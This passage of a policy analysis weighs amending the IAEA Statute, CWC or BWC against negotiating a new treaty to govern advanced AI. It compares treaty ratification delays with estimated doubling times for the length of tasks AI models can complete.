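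*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supplies draft articles. Only parties to the agreement could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The draft borrows from Article I of the NPT and cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as another precedent. Restricting chips to parties would give states a reason to join, which an IAEA amendment could hardly offer governments that are already members.

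New treaties have the advantage that their drafters can define training runs and chips directly, choose which states must ratify, and keep disputes over AI from affecting nuclear inspections. "IAEA for AI" usually refers to this approach, in which a new body copies some of the agency's functions. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, even many analysts who discuss that model think copying any one institution would be a mistake. Private companies play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear weapons, and the IAEA has had difficulties with enforcement.

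### What amendment offers and what it risks

The best argument for amendment is that nearly every state has already joined these treaties, whereas a new AI treaty would begin with no parties. The BWC is still gaining members; Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Wide membership matters more for AI than for most technologies because models and companies can move across borders easily.

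An amendment to the IAEA Statute or the CWC could also bind states that never accepted it, which no new treaty can do. If 121 IAEA members agreed to inspections of computing, a developer could not escape them by moving to one of the other 60, unless its new host left the agency. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and important states have stayed outside it for almost thirty years.

The third attraction, that the institutions already work, is weaker than it looks. The IAEA and the OPCW have inspectors, laboratories, budgets and confidentiality rules that a new agency might need a decade to build. But the skills of a chemist who samples a storage tank do not transfer to checking what a cluster of chips has been computing. The OPCW's experts found that staff still enter declaration data by hand, because nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations use non-standard formats,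 some of them handwritten. One declaration can run to more than 2,000 pages. The organisation would have to modernise its records before it could take on a register of AI models, and it is only now being advised to hire data scientists. It could immediately offer its legal standing and its experience of protecting commercial secrets.

The delays described in the earlier sections and the danger of reopening settled text weigh against this. In February 2026, for example, Ukraine announced that it would propose changes to the IAEA Statute so that members could respond when a state deliberately creates nuclear safety risks, according to NV's *Ukraine proposes changes to IAEA statute to limit Russian influence*. Ukrinform's *Ukraine initiates amendments to IAEA Statute* reports that the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, wants a mechanism for disqualifying such a state from the agency's decisions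 and told Ukraine's mission in Vienna to circulate the text. He did not name Russia, but the proposal is clearly aimed at it.

Members can propose such changes whether or not anyone raises AI. But an AI amendment would need votes from all sides, and governments could demand other changes in return for their support. Russia might support it only if Ukraine's proposal were defeated, while others might ask for more seats, more technical assistance or a settlement of Israel's place in a regional group. The risk is larger for the BWC because the dispute could extend to the ban itself. Opponents of Iran's amendment had this worry in 1996, even though the proposal concerned only one word.

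### Little demand or rigid rules

There may have been few amendments because governments were mostly content with the existing texts, rather than because the rules prevented changes. The BWC's purpose-based wording still applies after fifty years of advances in biology, and most parties told Iran that its proposed amendment was unnecessary. The IAEA budget amendment also suggests that governments felt little need for change, since two-thirds of members could bring it into force at any time by accepting it, but most have not bothered.

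If lack of demand explains the record, the record is weak evidence about AI, for which demand might be strong. The IAEA is a useful test case because its amendment rule has stayed the same since 1957 while the results have varied greatly. The first Board amendment took 16 months, and the 1999 one is still pending after 27 years. A fixed rule cannot explain that difference, but attention and self-interest explain it better, which is mildly encouraging for urgent proposals. Demand alone is not enough, though. In 2023, 99 states voted for a resolution urging members to accept the 1999 amendment, and fewer than a dozen have accepted it since.

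Under the CWC, by contrast, some of the apparent lack of demand for amendments is a result of the amendment rule. The parties have never held an Amendment Conference, but they have wanted changes badly enough to use the annex procedure three times and to force votes on attribution and anaesthetic aerosols. The annex changes were narrower, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, the attribution decision would have failed as an amendment, and governments do not propose amendments that they are certain to lose.

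More public concern about AI could therefore bring the IAEA another 121 acceptances, if there were a campaign on the scale of the nuclear security summits. But a government that held a veto and had decided to resist could still block an amendment.

### Whether a new treaty would be faster

A new treaty can enter into force quickly because its drafters choose the ratification threshold. The IAEA Statute needed 18 ratifications and took nine months, while the BWC needed 22 and took just under three years from its opening for signature. Both entered into force without having to persuade 121 governments. A threshold can also keep a treaty from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

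Most of the delay usually comes earlier, in the negotiation. UN discussions of the BWC went on for five years, but the convention moved quickly once the superpowers agreed. According to Tuzmukhamedov, the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the UN General Assembly approved the convention that December by 110 votes to none. States negotiated the later verification protocol for more than six years, and it never reached a vote.

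The closest test for AI is the effort to regulate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has not produced binding rules. States add protocols to that convention to cover new weapons, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At a review conference in November 2026, delegations from 128 states considered whether to start negotiating binding rules, and the United States and others opposed it, according to the Japanese newspaper Sekai Nippo. The conference agreed only to continue discussions. The states that blocked a new protocol could also block an AI amendment to the three treaties.

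A new treaty is therefore faster only if its supporters can leave the opponents out, as they can when banning a weapon that few countries want. If the opponents include the country with the most advanced AI companies, a treaty without it might come into force in a year but accomplish very little. Its main use would be to set rules that country could accept later, which states could not do through the CWC's amendment procedure.

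### Treaty delays and the pace of AI

Frederico Meyer, who chairs the BWC Working Group, said in December 2025 that science moves "at the speed of light" while diplomats are very slow, according to Asianet Newsable. This gap can be measured by comparing the delays with the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that the length of task that leading models complete 50 per cent of the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

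The table shows how many doublings would fit into some past delays. The IAEA and physical protection figures run from approval of the text to entry into force. The Novichok figure starts with the first proposal.

| Change | Delay | At 89 days | At 4.2 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First IAEA Board amendment | 16 months | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Novichok entries in the CWC schedules | 600 days | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
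| Third IAEA Board amendment | 63 months | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Physical protection amendment | About 130 months | 44 | 31 | 20 |

Even in the time the quickest IAEA amendment took, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would have grown about five to forty times, depending on the rate of growth. States that approved a text about today's models would therefore be applying it to quite different ones.

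The lower half of the table should not be taken literally. Twenty doublings would turn a one-hour task into about 500 years of full-time work, and nobody has shown that the trend can continue that far. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In March it had corrected an error, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, only about a third of one doubling. Its tasks come mostly from software and related work, and a model that improves at them does not necessarily become better at designing toxins. The choice among the three doubling times matters more than any of these caveats.

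Whether a rule goes out of date as the technology improves depends on how it is written. An amendment that set its threshold at a fixed quantity of computing could be obsolete before the last acceptance arrived, because developers would by then need less computing for the same result. A duty to test models before release contains no such number, so it would not go out of date in this way. An AI amendment could also let a technical body revise the threshold, much as the IAEA's Board can add to the Statute's list of nuclear materials. But legislatures would then have to accept a limit that others could change later, which would make some of them slower to accept the amendment.
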